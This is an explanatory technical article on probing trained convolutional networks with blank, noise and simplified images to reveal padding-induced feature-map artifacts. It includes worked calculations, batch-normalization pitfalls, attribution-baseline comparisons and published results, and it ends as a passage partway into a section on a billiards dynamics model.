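# Constant, random and simplified inputs as probes of a trained convolutional network

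## Why feed a trained network an image with nothing in it

A convolutional neural network processes an image by sliding small grids of learned weights over it, layer after layer, until a final layer produces a class label or a set of detected objects. After training, a researcher can feed the network any image and record the numbers, called activations, that each layer computes. Most such work uses photographs to learn which visual features a layer responds to. A baseline input is an artificial image with little or no content, such as one uniform value, random noise, or a single object on a uniform background. Because the image contains no scene, any systematic pattern in the activations must come from the network's arithmetic, mainly from how each layer handles the edge of its input.

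### The traffic-light case

The method came out of a fault in a traffic-light detector. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020), a preprint from Facebook AI, describes a publicly available model that gave a small but visible traffic light a high score in one frame of a road video and missed the same light in the next. The car had moved forward between the frames, which shifted the picture slightly vertically, and little else had changed. Engineers often assume that such a shift doesn't affect a convolutional network, because it applies the same weights at every location.

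The model was a single-shot detector (SSD), which scores candidate boxes directly from the activations of a few layers. For small objects it relied on its eleventh convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. Each filter produces a feature map, the grid of its activations over all positions. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged one filter's maps over the whole test set, and one scene's maps over all 512 filters. Both averages showed lines that matched nothing in the road scenes.

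The averages did not establish where the lines came from. In the average for a single scene, the lines varied with whichever maps dominated. Averaging over the test set removes the details of any one scene but keeps what road scenes have in common. Of the two filters the researchers plotted, one responded mainly in the top half of the picture and the other mainly to the street. A camera in a car records road in the lower part of nearly every frame, so the averages of any road-scene detector will be somewhat uneven from top to bottom. The missed light also had more than one possible cause. In the ICLR version of *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) note that aliasing, the distortion that arises when a layer samples its input too coarsely, can produce the same symptom.

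Feeding the detector an image of zeros removed the scene and made the lines in its feature maps stand out. They started at the borders and spread inward in the deeper layers. A filter has the same weights at every position, so if the image is also the same at every position, the filter should produce the same value everywhere. If the feature map is not flat, something other than the image must have given the filter different inputs at different positions.

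### A convolution worked by hand

Take a filter of nine weights and a patch of an image in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright:

```
filter          patch
-1  0  1        0  1  1
-1  0  1        0  1  1
-1  0  1        0  1  1
```

The layer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. Each row gives 1, so the total is 3. The layer then adds a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the image. If the bias is 1, the activation is 4. Over a uniform patch of ones, the products cancel and leave only the bias, so the activation is 1. Over a patch that goes from bright to dark (1, 1, 0 in each row), the activation is −2. A function called ReLU usually follows the convolution and turns every negative number into 0, so this activation becomes 0. The filter therefore responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right.

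Now feed it a blank image of five by five pixels, all of them 1. A 3×3 filter fits inside this image in only nine positions, so the feature map would shrink to 3×3. To keep the size, the layer can surround its input with a ring of zeros, which is zero padding. After the bias and the ReLU, the map is:

```
3  1  1  1  0
4  1  1  1  0
4  1  1  1  0
4  1  1  1  0
3  1  1  1  0
```

The 4s on the left equal the value that a real edge produces because the filter there covers one column of padded zeros and two columns of ones, the same numbers as in the patch above. The padding creates an edge that the blank image doesn't contain. The pattern differs from side to side (high on the left, low on the right, absent along most of the top and bottom) because the filter's weights are not symmetric. A pattern like this, which depends on location rather than image content, is called a feature-map artifact.

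If the blank image holds zeros instead of ones, the padding has the same value as the image, so every value in the first map equals the bias, which is 1. The next layer pads that map with zeros, so the border artifact still appears, but one layer later.

Many networks also apply batch normalization, which rescales each feature map using a mean and a spread collected during training. Alsallakh and colleagues observe that it tends to limit the range of values within a map and to bring different maps to a similar range, which affects how artifacts accumulate in the next layer. After the ReLU, all remaining artifacts are positive, so they cannot cancel when a researcher averages many maps. Suppose a layer holds the filter above and its mirror image. Before the ReLU, the left border has the values 4 and −2, which average to 1, the same as the interior. After the ReLU, the values are 4 and 0, which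 average to 2, so the border becomes visible. Alsallakh and colleagues therefore recommend including such layers, as well as the convolutions, when inspecting a network.

Stride is the step by which the filter moves. At stride 2 it skips every other position, so the map comes out about half as wide. The steps do not always fit the padded input. For example, a row of six cells becomes eight with a zero added at each end. A filter three cells wide that moves two cells at a time covers cells 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, and never reaches cell 8, the zero on the right. This is uneven padding, because the layer uses the padding on only one side. A row of five, padded to seven, fits exactly. Dilation is the spacing between the weights of a filter. At dilation 2, a 3×3 filter takes its nine values from a 5×5 area and skips the cells in between.

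The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can influence it. With 3×3 filters at stride 1, it measures 3×3 pixels after one layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three. The influence of the padding likewise reaches one cell further into the map with each layer. Strides above 1 shrink the map, so each cell makes up more of its width, from less than half a percent when the map is 224 cells wide to a seventh when it is 7 cells wide.

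### How a layer fills its edge

Alsallakh and colleagues give two reasons why networks need padding. Without it, the maps shrink at every layer, which limits the network's depth and makes it hard to join maps from different layers, as ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, does. Pixels near the border would also count for less. An unpadded 3×3 filter uses a corner pixel once and a pixel well inside the image nine times.

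Padding can use values other than zero. The table shows five padding modes applied to the row 5 7 2 9, with two padded cells on each side. The last column gives the number of products that include a corner pixel when the filter is 3×3 and the padding is one cell wide.

| Padding mode | What fills the edge | Padded row | Products with the corner pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0 0 \| 5 7 2 9 \| 0 0 | 4 |
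| Symmetric mirror | A mirror image that includes the border cell | 7 5 \| 5 7 2 9 \| 9 2 | 9 |
| Reflect | A mirror image that leaves out the border cell | 2 7 \| 5 7 2 9 \| 2 7 | 4 |
| Replicate | Copies of the border cell | 5 5 \| 5 7 2 9 \| 9 9 | 9 |
| Circular | Cells from the opposite side | 2 9 \| 5 7 2 9 \| 5 7 | 9 |

Every mode except zero padding takes its values from the map itself, so a uniform map stays uniform up to its edge. The blank image above would give a 1 in all 25 positions under any of them. Some of these modes still use certain pixels more than others. Under reflect padding, the pixel one step diagonally in from the corner enters 16 products, so pixels just inside the border are overused while those on the border are underused. Replicate padding matches symmetric padding when the padding is one cell wide, but with a 5×5 filter and two cells of padding, the corner pixel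 enters 36 products, compared with 25 for an interior pixel. Alsallakh and colleagues call this unequal use of pixels foveation, after the eye's ability to resolve the center of a scene better than its periphery.

Zero padding was by far the most common mode in 2021, and Alsallakh and colleagues report that it can make training and inference up to 50% faster than other methods. It is still the usual choice, according to *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), but the network in that paper, which simulates a physical process in a metal, combines three modes. It pads the left and right edges circularly, the top with zeros because the simulated quantities are close to zero there, and the bottom by replication because the metal's composition stays constant below the simulated region. Few photographs provide such reasons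 for choosing a mode, and nothing in a road scene, for example, suggests that the pixels beyond the frame would be zero.

Zeros at the border also carry information. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) contains an early form of the argument that, because padded values are constant and unrelated to the image, a filter whose receptive field includes them can respond to its own position. Alsallakh and colleagues remark that developers knew about such border effects but assumed networks would deal with them implicitly. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) gives some support for that assumption. In it, a network trained to sharpen low-resolution images learned to bring its error near the edge to roughly the same level under every padding method tested, including zeros. Its overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which fits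 the hypothesis that the correction uses some of the network's capacity. An acceptable output therefore does not rule out artifacts in earlier layers.

Researchers who study those layers can mistake an artifact for a finding. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reports that a group of units in a late layer of a model of neural activity responded strongly to every stimulus. Padding at the edges of the feature maps caused this, and the group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central regions. They still kept the edge units in their analysis because they considered the artifacts part of the network's normal operation.

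### The three baseline inputs

The 2020 preprint used an image of zeros, sets of random images, and plain images with one traffic light each. In December 2021, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues presented these three kinds of input as a general debugging method in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, a paper for a workshop on explainable AI.

A constant input, in which every pixel has the same value, makes faint lines, grids and checkerboards easier to see because the rest of each map is nearly flat. A random input, whose pixels the researcher draws independently from a fixed distribution, can expose systematic bias by location because the noise has the same distribution everywhere in the image. Since neither of these inputs can trigger a response to an object, researchers use a simplified input, one visual stimulus on a constant background, to study how the network's arithmetic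 alters that response.

Padding is one reason to use more than one kind of probe image. A network with symmetric padding turns a constant input into constant maps at every layer, so the test would show no border artifacts even if the network produced them on varied images. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the traffic-light detector to symmetric padding, they checked it with the average over 30 random images instead.

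### The other meaning of "baseline"

In research on explaining neural networks, "baseline" more often means the reference point used by feature-attribution methods, which divide the credit for a prediction among the pixels of an image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every additive method of this kind needs a reference point. Most of these methods divide up the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, where $f$ is the network's score for a class, $x$ the image and $x'$ the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses the term "baseline input" for $x'$.

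Integrated gradients, one of the best-known of these methods, follows a straight line from the baseline to the image and accumulates the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the calculation, which in standard notation gives pixel $i$ the credit

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

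The credits of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline receives no credit. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph receive no credit, even if the network depends heavily on them. The choice of baseline also affects how well the method scores. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18 classifier, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a quality score for integrated gradients of 0.156 with an image of zeros as the baseline, 0.272 with the mean color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

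An image of zeros can serve as an attribution baseline or as a probe of a network's layers, but the requirements differ. Probing involves neither the second image nor the subtraction used in attribution. An attribution baseline should represent the absence of the class in question, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines this by the output alone, requiring a score close to zero for that class. A blurred photograph may be a reasonable baseline, but it is of little use as a probe because it still contains the layout of the scene. An image can also score near zero for every object class and still produce strong patterns inside a zero-padded network.

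## Running the test: choosing the input, recording the layers, averaging the maps

Probing a network takes one forward pass per image, with no labels or further training. Most of the work is preparing the image correctly and reducing thousands of feature maps to something a person can look at. The steps below follow the 2021 workshop paper by Alsallakh and colleagues and include the settings.

1. Build the input at the image size that the network receives in use. Write the values directly into the array that the first layer reads, after any preprocessing.
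2. Set the network to inference mode, so that batch normalization uses the statistics it stored during training.
3. Record the output of every layer, including normalization, ReLU and pooling layers.
4. Run the image through the network. For a random input, repeat this with new images (published examples use between one and 30).
5. In each layer, average the feature maps over all filters, and for random inputs over all images too.
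6. Display the averages in order of depth. Label each with its height, width, number of filters, and lowest and highest value.
7. Open the individual maps of any layer whose average shows a pattern, and of a few layers whose average looks flat.

Uneven padding depends on the image size, so a network probed at a convenient size may show different artifacts than it does at the size used in practice.

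### Which image is "zero"

An image file usually stores each color as a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks rarely receive those numbers. The *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a deep-learning library, lists the preprocessing for ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. This preprocessing rescales the colors to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). The red value of a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about −2.12.

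| Uniform image | Red, green, blue in the file | Values the first layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Mean color of the dataset | 123.7, 116.3, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Medium gray | 127.5, 127.5, 127.5 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

An "image of zeros" is black if the zeros go in before preprocessing and a slightly warm gray if they go in after. The two give different results because the network adds its padding after preprocessing, so the padded zeros have the dataset's mean color. A black image reaches the first layer as a dark field in a gray frame, so the border artifact appears one layer earlier than with the gray image.

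An ordinary image file cannot store the mean color exactly. The nearest whole numbers are 124, 116 and 104, which become 0.006, −0.005 and 0.008 after preprocessing instead of zero. This difference leaves a faint border in the first layer, which is one reason to write the array directly.

The table doesn't apply to every network. PyTorch warns that there is no standard way to preprocess images for its pretrained models, and that the method can vary between model families and between versions of the weights. Zero is black if preprocessing only rescales colors to between 0 and 1, and medium gray if it rescales them to between −1 and 1. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest a gray, white or black image, depending on the dataset and the model. Trying all three is quick, and an artifact may be visible with only some of them. In their 2020 preprint, Alsallakh and colleagues used a saturated constant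 image to reveal the artifacts of a padding method that fills the edge by resizing the feature map.

Resizing is another preprocessing step to avoid. For ResNet-50, the standard pipeline resizes a photograph to 256 or 232 pixels, depending on the version of the weights, and then cuts out the central 224. This leaves a uniform image unchanged, but in a noise image resizing blends neighboring pixels, so they are no longer independent. An object on a plain background changes size, and the crop may cut it off if it is near the edge.

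### Why batch normalization needs its stored statistics

Batch normalization behaves differently in training and in use. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* gives the calculation, which for an activation $x$ is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns for each filter, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.00001 by default, that prevents division by zero. In inference mode, $m$ and $v$ are running estimates from training. In training mode, the layer computes them for each filter over all positions and images in the current batch.

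Suppose the batch is one blank image and a filter's map is uniform. In training mode, the batch mean $m$ equals the activation $x$ at every position, so the normalized value is zero and the output is $\beta$ everywhere, whatever $x$ is. A filter that responds strongly to white and weakly to black then produces the same map for both.

If the map is almost uniform, training mode exaggerates the unevenness. In a map of 56 by 56 cells where every value is 1 except in the left column, where it is 1.01, the variance is about 0.0000018. With $\gamma = 1$, normalization increases the difference from 0.01 to about 2.9. With a stored variance of 1, the difference would stay at 0.01. A researcher who forgets to switch modes could therefore report a strong border artifact that hardly exists when the network is in use.

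Running the test in training mode can also damage the model. By default, each pass moves a batch normalization layer's stored mean and variance a tenth of the way toward the current batch's values. After ten passes with blank images, the original statistics have a weight of only 35%, and any later test on photographs uses the altered values. Turning off gradient computation does not prevent this, because the layer updates its statistics whenever it is in training mode.

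Some layers keep no running estimates, an option developers can choose with the `track_running_stats` setting. These layers use the current batch in both modes, so switching to inference mode changes nothing. For such a network, the researcher would have to collect statistics on photographs and fix them in place before running the test.

### Recording before or after ReLU

A typical block has a convolution, batch normalization and a ReLU, and a researcher can record the maps after each. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the traffic-light detector's maps after the ReLU. The next layer receives these values, so they show which artifacts can spread, while the values before the ReLU show where an artifact starts.

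Maps recorded before and after the ReLU can disagree. The edge filter in the worked convolution above raised the left border of a blank image by 3 and lowered the right border by 3. With a bias of −5, its output before the ReLU is −5 in the interior, −2 at the left border and −8 at the right border. After the ReLU, all three are 0, so the border artifact doesn't affect the next layer for this image. But in a photograph where the scene adds 4 to every position, the left border would be 2 after the ReLU while the interior stayed at 0. A flat map after the ReLU is therefore weak evidence that a filter treats all positions alike, so it is worth recording both maps.

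Some implementations save memory by overwriting the ReLU's input with its output. If the recording program keeps only a reference to the input, it ends up with the ReLU's output under the previous layer's label. Copying each layer's output as soon as the layer produces it avoids this.

### The mean feature map

A single layer often has hundreds of filters, too many to inspect one by one at every depth. The mean feature map reduces them to one picture. If $A^{(s)}_{c}(i,j)$ is the activation of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ for image $s$, a layer with $C$ filters has the mean map

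$$M(i,j) = \frac{1}{k\,C}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\sum_{c=1}^{C} A^{(s)}_{c}(i,j),$$

where $k$ is the number of images, which is 1 for a constant input. Alsallakh and colleagues give two reasons for averaging besides saving time: it reinforces artifacts that recur in many maps, and it partly washes out harmless variation.

It can also wash out the artifacts. Give the same edge filter a bias of 4 and pair it with its mirror image. For a blank image of ones with zero padding, the maps are:

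```
filter           mirror image     mean
6  4  4  4  2    2  4  4  4  6    4  4  4  4  4
7  4  4  4  1    1  4  4  4  7    4  4  4  4  4
7  4  4  4  1    1  4  4  4  7    4  4  4  4  4
7  4  4  4  1    1  4  4  4  7    4  4  4  4  4
6  4  4  4  2    2  4  4  4  6    4  4  4  4  4
```

Both filters have a strong artifact on each side, but their mean is flat. Every value is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing here, unlike in the earlier example with a bias of 1. In trained networks, dips below the interior level also remain after the ReLU. Alsallakh and colleagues report that in the second layer of the traffic-light detector, the average after the ReLU was lower at the left border and higher at the other three.

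Averaging can also dilute an artifact that appears in only a few maps. In a layer of 512 filters, one map with a border 5 units above its interior raises the border of the mean by only 0.01. In the 2021 paper, Alsallakh and colleagues fed zeros to DeepLab-V3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and examined the individual maps of one late layer. Most were constant, but several showed the artifact as multiple lines. Filters with large activations also contribute more to the average, even if the next layer gives more weight to filters with small ones.

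Two statistics avoid the cancellation because the researcher computes them for each map before averaging over filters. The first is the standard deviation of a map's values across positions. It is 1.67 for both maps above, so their average is also 1.67, whereas the standard deviation of the mean map is 0. The second is the average along one border minus the average in the center. For the first filter this difference is +2.6 on the left and −2.6 on the right, and the signs are reversed for its mirror image. The researcher has to keep the four sides separate and take absolute values before averaging over filters, or the differences cancel again.

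The standard deviation responds to any unevenness in a map, including lines and grids in the interior, but doesn't show where it is. The border difference shows which side is affected, but it misses a line that has moved inward. With random inputs, the standard deviation of a single map mostly measures the noise, so each filter's maps need to be averaged over the images before it is computed.

A third option, which keeps the location, is to subtract each map's central value, take absolute values, and then average over the filters. In the example, this gives 3 along most of the left and right borders, 2 in the corners and 0 elsewhere. None of these measures prevents dilution, so it also helps to list the filters with the largest deviations. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) proposes using activation patterns to locate individual neurons that respond to padding, which avoids the layer average.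 It concludes that the vast majority of models trained with fixed padding, such as zeros, probably contain such neurons.

### Choosing a color scale

Plotting software commonly assigns the darkest color to a map's lowest value and the brightest to its highest. A map that runs from 1 to 1.0003 then shows as much contrast as one that runs from 1 to 4. Even rounding errors in a constant map can appear as a bold pattern. Using a single color scale for the whole layer prevents this, but a few maps with large values can then make all the others look blank. With either scale, printing the lowest and highest values beside each map lets readers see how much it actually varies.

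To judge whether a deviation in a convolution's output is large, a researcher can compare it with the filter's normal spread. Batch normalization stores the variance of each filter's output on the training images, and the square root of that variance gives the spread. A border that differs by a thousandth of the spread is unlikely to matter by itself, even if it looks bright.

Alsallakh and colleagues recommend trying several visual representations, with the average of all ImageNet photographs as an example. In ordinary color, the average hardly shows any variation by location. When they averaged its three color channels and plotted the result as a heat map, a difference in brightness between the top and the bottom became visible. For the traffic-light detector, they enlarged the corners of the maps, since a border one cell wide is easy to overlook in a large map. Smoothing can blur such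 a border when a small map is enlarged, so it is better to draw each cell as a plain square. A scale with different colors for values above and below the interior preserves the sign of each deviation.

### The 2021 tool and the remaining code

The 2021 paper includes a screenshot of an interactive tool showing an overview of the artifacts in ResNet-18. Small red arrows mark the layers that shrink the maps. Users could move from a layer's mean map to its individual maps. According to the acknowledgments in the ICLR paper by Alsallakh and colleagues, Shubham Muttepawar built an interactive tool from the team's analysis scripts, with guidance from a front-end specialist and a user-experience designer.

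Alsallakh and colleagues call their methods open-source, but the 2021 paper gives no address for the code. The ICLR paper refers readers to its supplementary material and a project website for the scripts. In January 2026 that website hosted a different program, from *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects* by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, which let visitors pick a padding method and see how many products each pixel near the top-left corner contributes to. The page had no feature-map viewer or scripts. Anyone repeating the test will probably have to write the code, but the seven steps need only a trained model, a way to record its layers and a plotting library.

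## Constant inputs

With a constant input, a researcher can calculate most of the activations by hand before running the network. The calculation shows how far the effect of the padding can reach in each layer and which parts of the network a constant input doesn't test.

### Away from the border

Suppose every cell of a layer's input holds the same list of numbers $a$, one per channel. In the first layer the channels are red, green and blue, and in later layers they are the feature maps of the layer before. Let $K_{c,d}(u,v)$ be the weight that filter $c$ applies to channel $d$ at row $u$ and column $v$ of its grid. Away from the border, all the weights for channel $d$ multiply the same number $a_d$, so only their sum matters:

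$$W_{c,d}=\sum_{u,v}K_{c,d}(u,v).$$

With $b$ as the list of biases, layer $n$ computes

$$a_n=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_n\,a_{n-1}+b_n)$$

at every interior position, and the map stays uniform there.

Batch normalization in inference mode fits the same formula, because it multiplies each filter's output by a fixed number and adds another. In the symbols of the previous section, the effective bias is $\gamma(b-m)/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}+\beta$. A convolution without its own bias therefore still has an effective bias if batch normalization follows it.

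Stride and dilation only change which cells a filter reads, and in the interior all cells are equal. Pooling returns the value it receives, and the shortcut connections in ResNet add one uniform map to another. Transposed convolution, which some networks use to enlarge their maps, is an exception. With a filter three cells wide and a stride of two, its output cells alternate between the input multiplied by one weight and the input multiplied by the sum of the other two, so a uniform input can produce a grid even in the interior.

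A short program can also check the recording code by applying the formula layer by layer to a single position and comparing the results with the center of each recorded map. If they differ, the likely causes are wrong preprocessing, a network left in training mode, a mislabeled layer, or a border effect that has reached the center.

### How the border effect spreads

At a zero-padded border, some of the weights multiply zeros. In this example, a three-layer network receives a row of six zeros. The first layer has a bias of 1. The second and third have the weights (−1, 2, 0.5) and no bias. The table adds a fourth layer with the same weights, and its last column gives the value from the interior formula.

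| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Layer 3 | 5.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Layer 4 | 12.125 | 0 | 4.375 | 3.25 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.375 |

In layer 1, every cell equals the bias. In layer 2, the weight −1 falls on the padding at the first cell, leaving 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. At the last cell, the weight 0.5 falls on the padding, leaving −1 + 2 = 1.

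The input to layer 3 is already uneven. The second output cell is −1 × 2.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, which is below the interior value because the high input cell to its left is multiplied by a negative weight. The output now has a high cell next to a low one, where the input had only a high cell. In a two-dimensional map, this would appear as two parallel lines along the left edge. By layer 4, the effects from the two sides have met, no cell has the interior value, and the ReLU has replaced two negative results with 0.

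A shortcut makes longer examples easier to follow. Write each cell as the interior value plus a deviation $e$. A padded zero is then a cell with deviation $-a$, and, before the ReLU, the next layer's deviations are the filter applied to the current ones:

$$e'_i=\sum_k w_k\,e_{i+k}.$$

For the first cell of layer 3, the padding deviates by −1.5 and the cell itself by 1, which gives (−1)(−1.5) + 2(1) = 3.5. Adding the interior value of 2.25 gives 5.75, as in the table. By the same formula, padding has a stronger effect where the map it surrounds has larger values.

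With filters three cells wide at stride 1, the affected band in layer $n$ is $n-1$ cells wide on each side if the input is all zeros. For any other constant it is $n$ cells wide, because the padding already differs from the image in the first layer. For example, six ones fed into a layer with the weights (−1, 2, 0.5) directly produce the layer 2 row of the table. A filter of width $k$ with dilation $d$ widens the band by $d(k-1)/2$ cells on each side.

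These widths limit how far the effect can reach, and the weights determine how strong it is. With the blurring weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) in place of (−1, 2, 0.5), the left side of layer 2 starts 0.75, 1, 1 and the left side of layer 3 starts 0.625, 0.9375, 1. The map darkens smoothly toward its edge, without separate lines. The lines in the first example come from the mixture of positive and negative weights.

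Pooling shrinks the band along with the map, but the share of the map that the padding can affect still grows with depth. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3×3 filters. Pooling halves the map's width and height after each block. The next table shows how the band changes through the network for a 224×224-pixel image filled with a nonzero constant.

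| Block | Map width | Band on each side | Uniform cells left in the middle | Position readout on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 2 | 220 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 112 | 3 | 106 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 56 | 5 | 46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.66 |

For a zero-valued image, the first band is one cell wide. The other four rows are the same as for other constants, because the extra cell those constants produce disappears at the first pooling layer.

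The last column comes from *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), in which Islam, Jia and Bruce froze a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to predict, from a single block's activations, how far right each position is. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order of positions is perfect. The readout improves with depth, as expected if the position information came from the border. Later blocks also have more feature maps, which could explain part of the improvement, since the first block has 64 and blocks 4 and 5 have 512. However, block 5 still scored higher than block 4.

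### The traffic-light detector's maps

Alsallakh and colleagues tested the traffic-light detector, whose feature maps come from the compact image classifier MobileNet-v1, with an image of zeros. The mean map of the first layer was uniform, and that of the second was uniform except for a border one cell wide. In the following layers, the deviations at the border became thicker and more varied and formed several lines on each side. From the eighth ReLU onward, the lines moved inward and came to resemble those the researchers had seen with road scenes.

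The first two maps match the calculation exactly. As in the row of six cells, the sides differ because the filters' weights are not symmetric.

The layer at which the lines become conspicuous depends on the weights, so the calculation cannot predict it. The sizes of the maps probably help explain why it is the eighth. MobileNet-v1 halves its maps four times before the layer that the detector uses for small objects, and each halving also shrinks the band, which stays at three cells or fewer. Five layers in a row, including the eighth, then keep the maps at 45 by 80 cells, and the band can widen by one cell in each of them, to six or seven cells.

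The pattern also reached the detector's output. For the image of zeros, the detector correctly rated all 3,600 locations as background. But its background score was higher in a band near the top, and its traffic-light score was much lower there than elsewhere. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to the detector weighting each feature map differently for each category. The artifacts also distorted the detector's proposed boxes. A low traffic-light score on an empty image doesn't prove that the detector would miss a real light in that band, and testing that requires an image with a light in it.

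### Zero, black and white

The three usual constants produce different borders. Take the edge filter from the first worked convolution, with −1, 0 and 1 in each row and a bias of 1, and let it read only the red channel of an image preprocessed for ResNet-50. Away from the corners, its values after the ReLU are:

| Constant | Red value in the network | Left border | Interior | Right border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
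| Mean color (zero) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | −2.12 | 0 | 1 | 7.36 |
| White | 2.25 | 7.75 | 1 | 0 |

Because the padding is gray, a white image has a dark-to-bright edge on the left and a black image has one on the right. A researcher who tried only one of these images would conclude that this filter has an artifact on one side.

In the first layer, before the ReLU, the deviation at the border is proportional to the constant's distance from zero, so a brighter or darker image can make a faint artifact stronger. Deeper in the network, the effects of the image and the biases mix, and the black and white patterns are no longer close to negatives of each other. A zero-valued image shows the effect of the biases alone.

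Islam and colleagues also applied their position readout to all-black and all-white images, this time using all five blocks together. They had trained the readout on photographs, and it had no padding of its own. The table gives the rank correlation for left-to-right position.

| Network | Photographs | Black image | White image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout on the raw pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
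| Readout on VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Readout on ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The black and white images contain no information about position, so the network must have supplied it. In these networks the border effect evidently reaches far enough across the maps for a single small layer to put most positions in the right order. White scored higher than black with VGG-16, but not always. When the task was to predict vertical stripes, black scored 0.54 and white 0.44. The correlations also somewhat overstate how well the readout did on the blank images. Its average error with VGG-16 was slightly larger on black (0.164) and white (0.157) than on photographs (0.149), so it ordered positions better on the blank images but predicted their values less accurately. A readout can show that the activations contain information about position, but not that the classifier uses it.

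The value of a constant can matter even more when the network has no padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, pasted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, onto plain canvases. Each photograph occupied one square of a grid. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each kind of canvas, with and without padding, to classify the photograph wherever it lay. These are the accuracies on the largest grid, 13 by 13 squares:

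| Canvas | With zero padding | Without padding |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| Dataset mean | 80.5% | 48.7% |
| White | 79.7% | 24.9% |

The researchers normalized the photographs but not the canvases, so the black canvas consisted of exact zeros. A filter receives the same input from a photograph surrounded by zeros as from one with zero padding, so the black canvas could replace the padding that the network lacked. The mean-color canvas did not have this effect because its values were about 0.48, whereas the mean color is zero in the ResNet-50 pipeline. These images contained photographs and each network had trained on its own canvas, so the accuracies do not measure the artifacts that a constant input would reveal in an ordinary classifier.

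### What a constant input hides

In the table of borders above, the edge filter's interior value was 1 for all three constants because its weights sum to zero, which leaves only the bias. The same happens with every filter that only compares neighboring cells, including edge detectors, which are common in trained networks. In the interior, a constant input therefore doesn't show what such a filter responds to.

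The border may still reveal it, unless the weights that fall on the padding also sum to zero. A quarter turn of the edge filter puts −1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and 1 along the bottom. The column that falls on the padding at the left border is then −1, 0, 1, which sums to zero, so the left border looks the same as the interior. Only the top and bottom of the map show an artifact.

Weights can also cancel across color channels. A filter that subtracts green from red gives nearly the same interior value for black, gray and white images, because red and green are almost equal in each after preprocessing. A uniform red image would give a different value. If color filters matter to the task, a few colored constants are worth adding to the usual three.

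Even when the weights don't cancel, the interior of the output map depends only on their sum. A 3×3 filter that copies its central cell and one that averages all nine cells produce the same interior map. In a layer with 512 input channels, each filter has 4,608 weights, but the interior value depends only on 512 sums, one per channel.

Units that stay below their threshold are also invisible after the ReLU, like the edge filter with a bias of −5 in the previous section. The next layer pads this map of zeros with more zeros, so the channel causes no border effect there either. With a photograph that activates the filter, the same padding would cause one. Different constants activate different filters, which is another reason to try several. But a filter whose weights sum to zero in every channel and whose bias is negative stays off in the interior for every constant.

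Symmetric, replicate, circular and reflect padding all keep a uniform map uniform, so a constant input reveals no border effects in a network that uses them. Their absence in this test is not evidence that they will be absent when the network processes photographs.

Alsallakh and colleagues tested distribution padding, a resizing method, with a saturated constant input. In a VGG-19, the method produced artifacts that grew inward from the boundary.

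### A billiards model with no picture

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in effect tested the calculation experimentally in *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction*. They used a model that takes four frames of simulated billiards as input and predicts where three balls will go. A convolutional module first produces a feature map of the whole frame. The model then crops the part of the map inside each ball's bounding box and passes these crops to a second network, which makes the prediction. The model uses the box coordinates only to decide where to crop.

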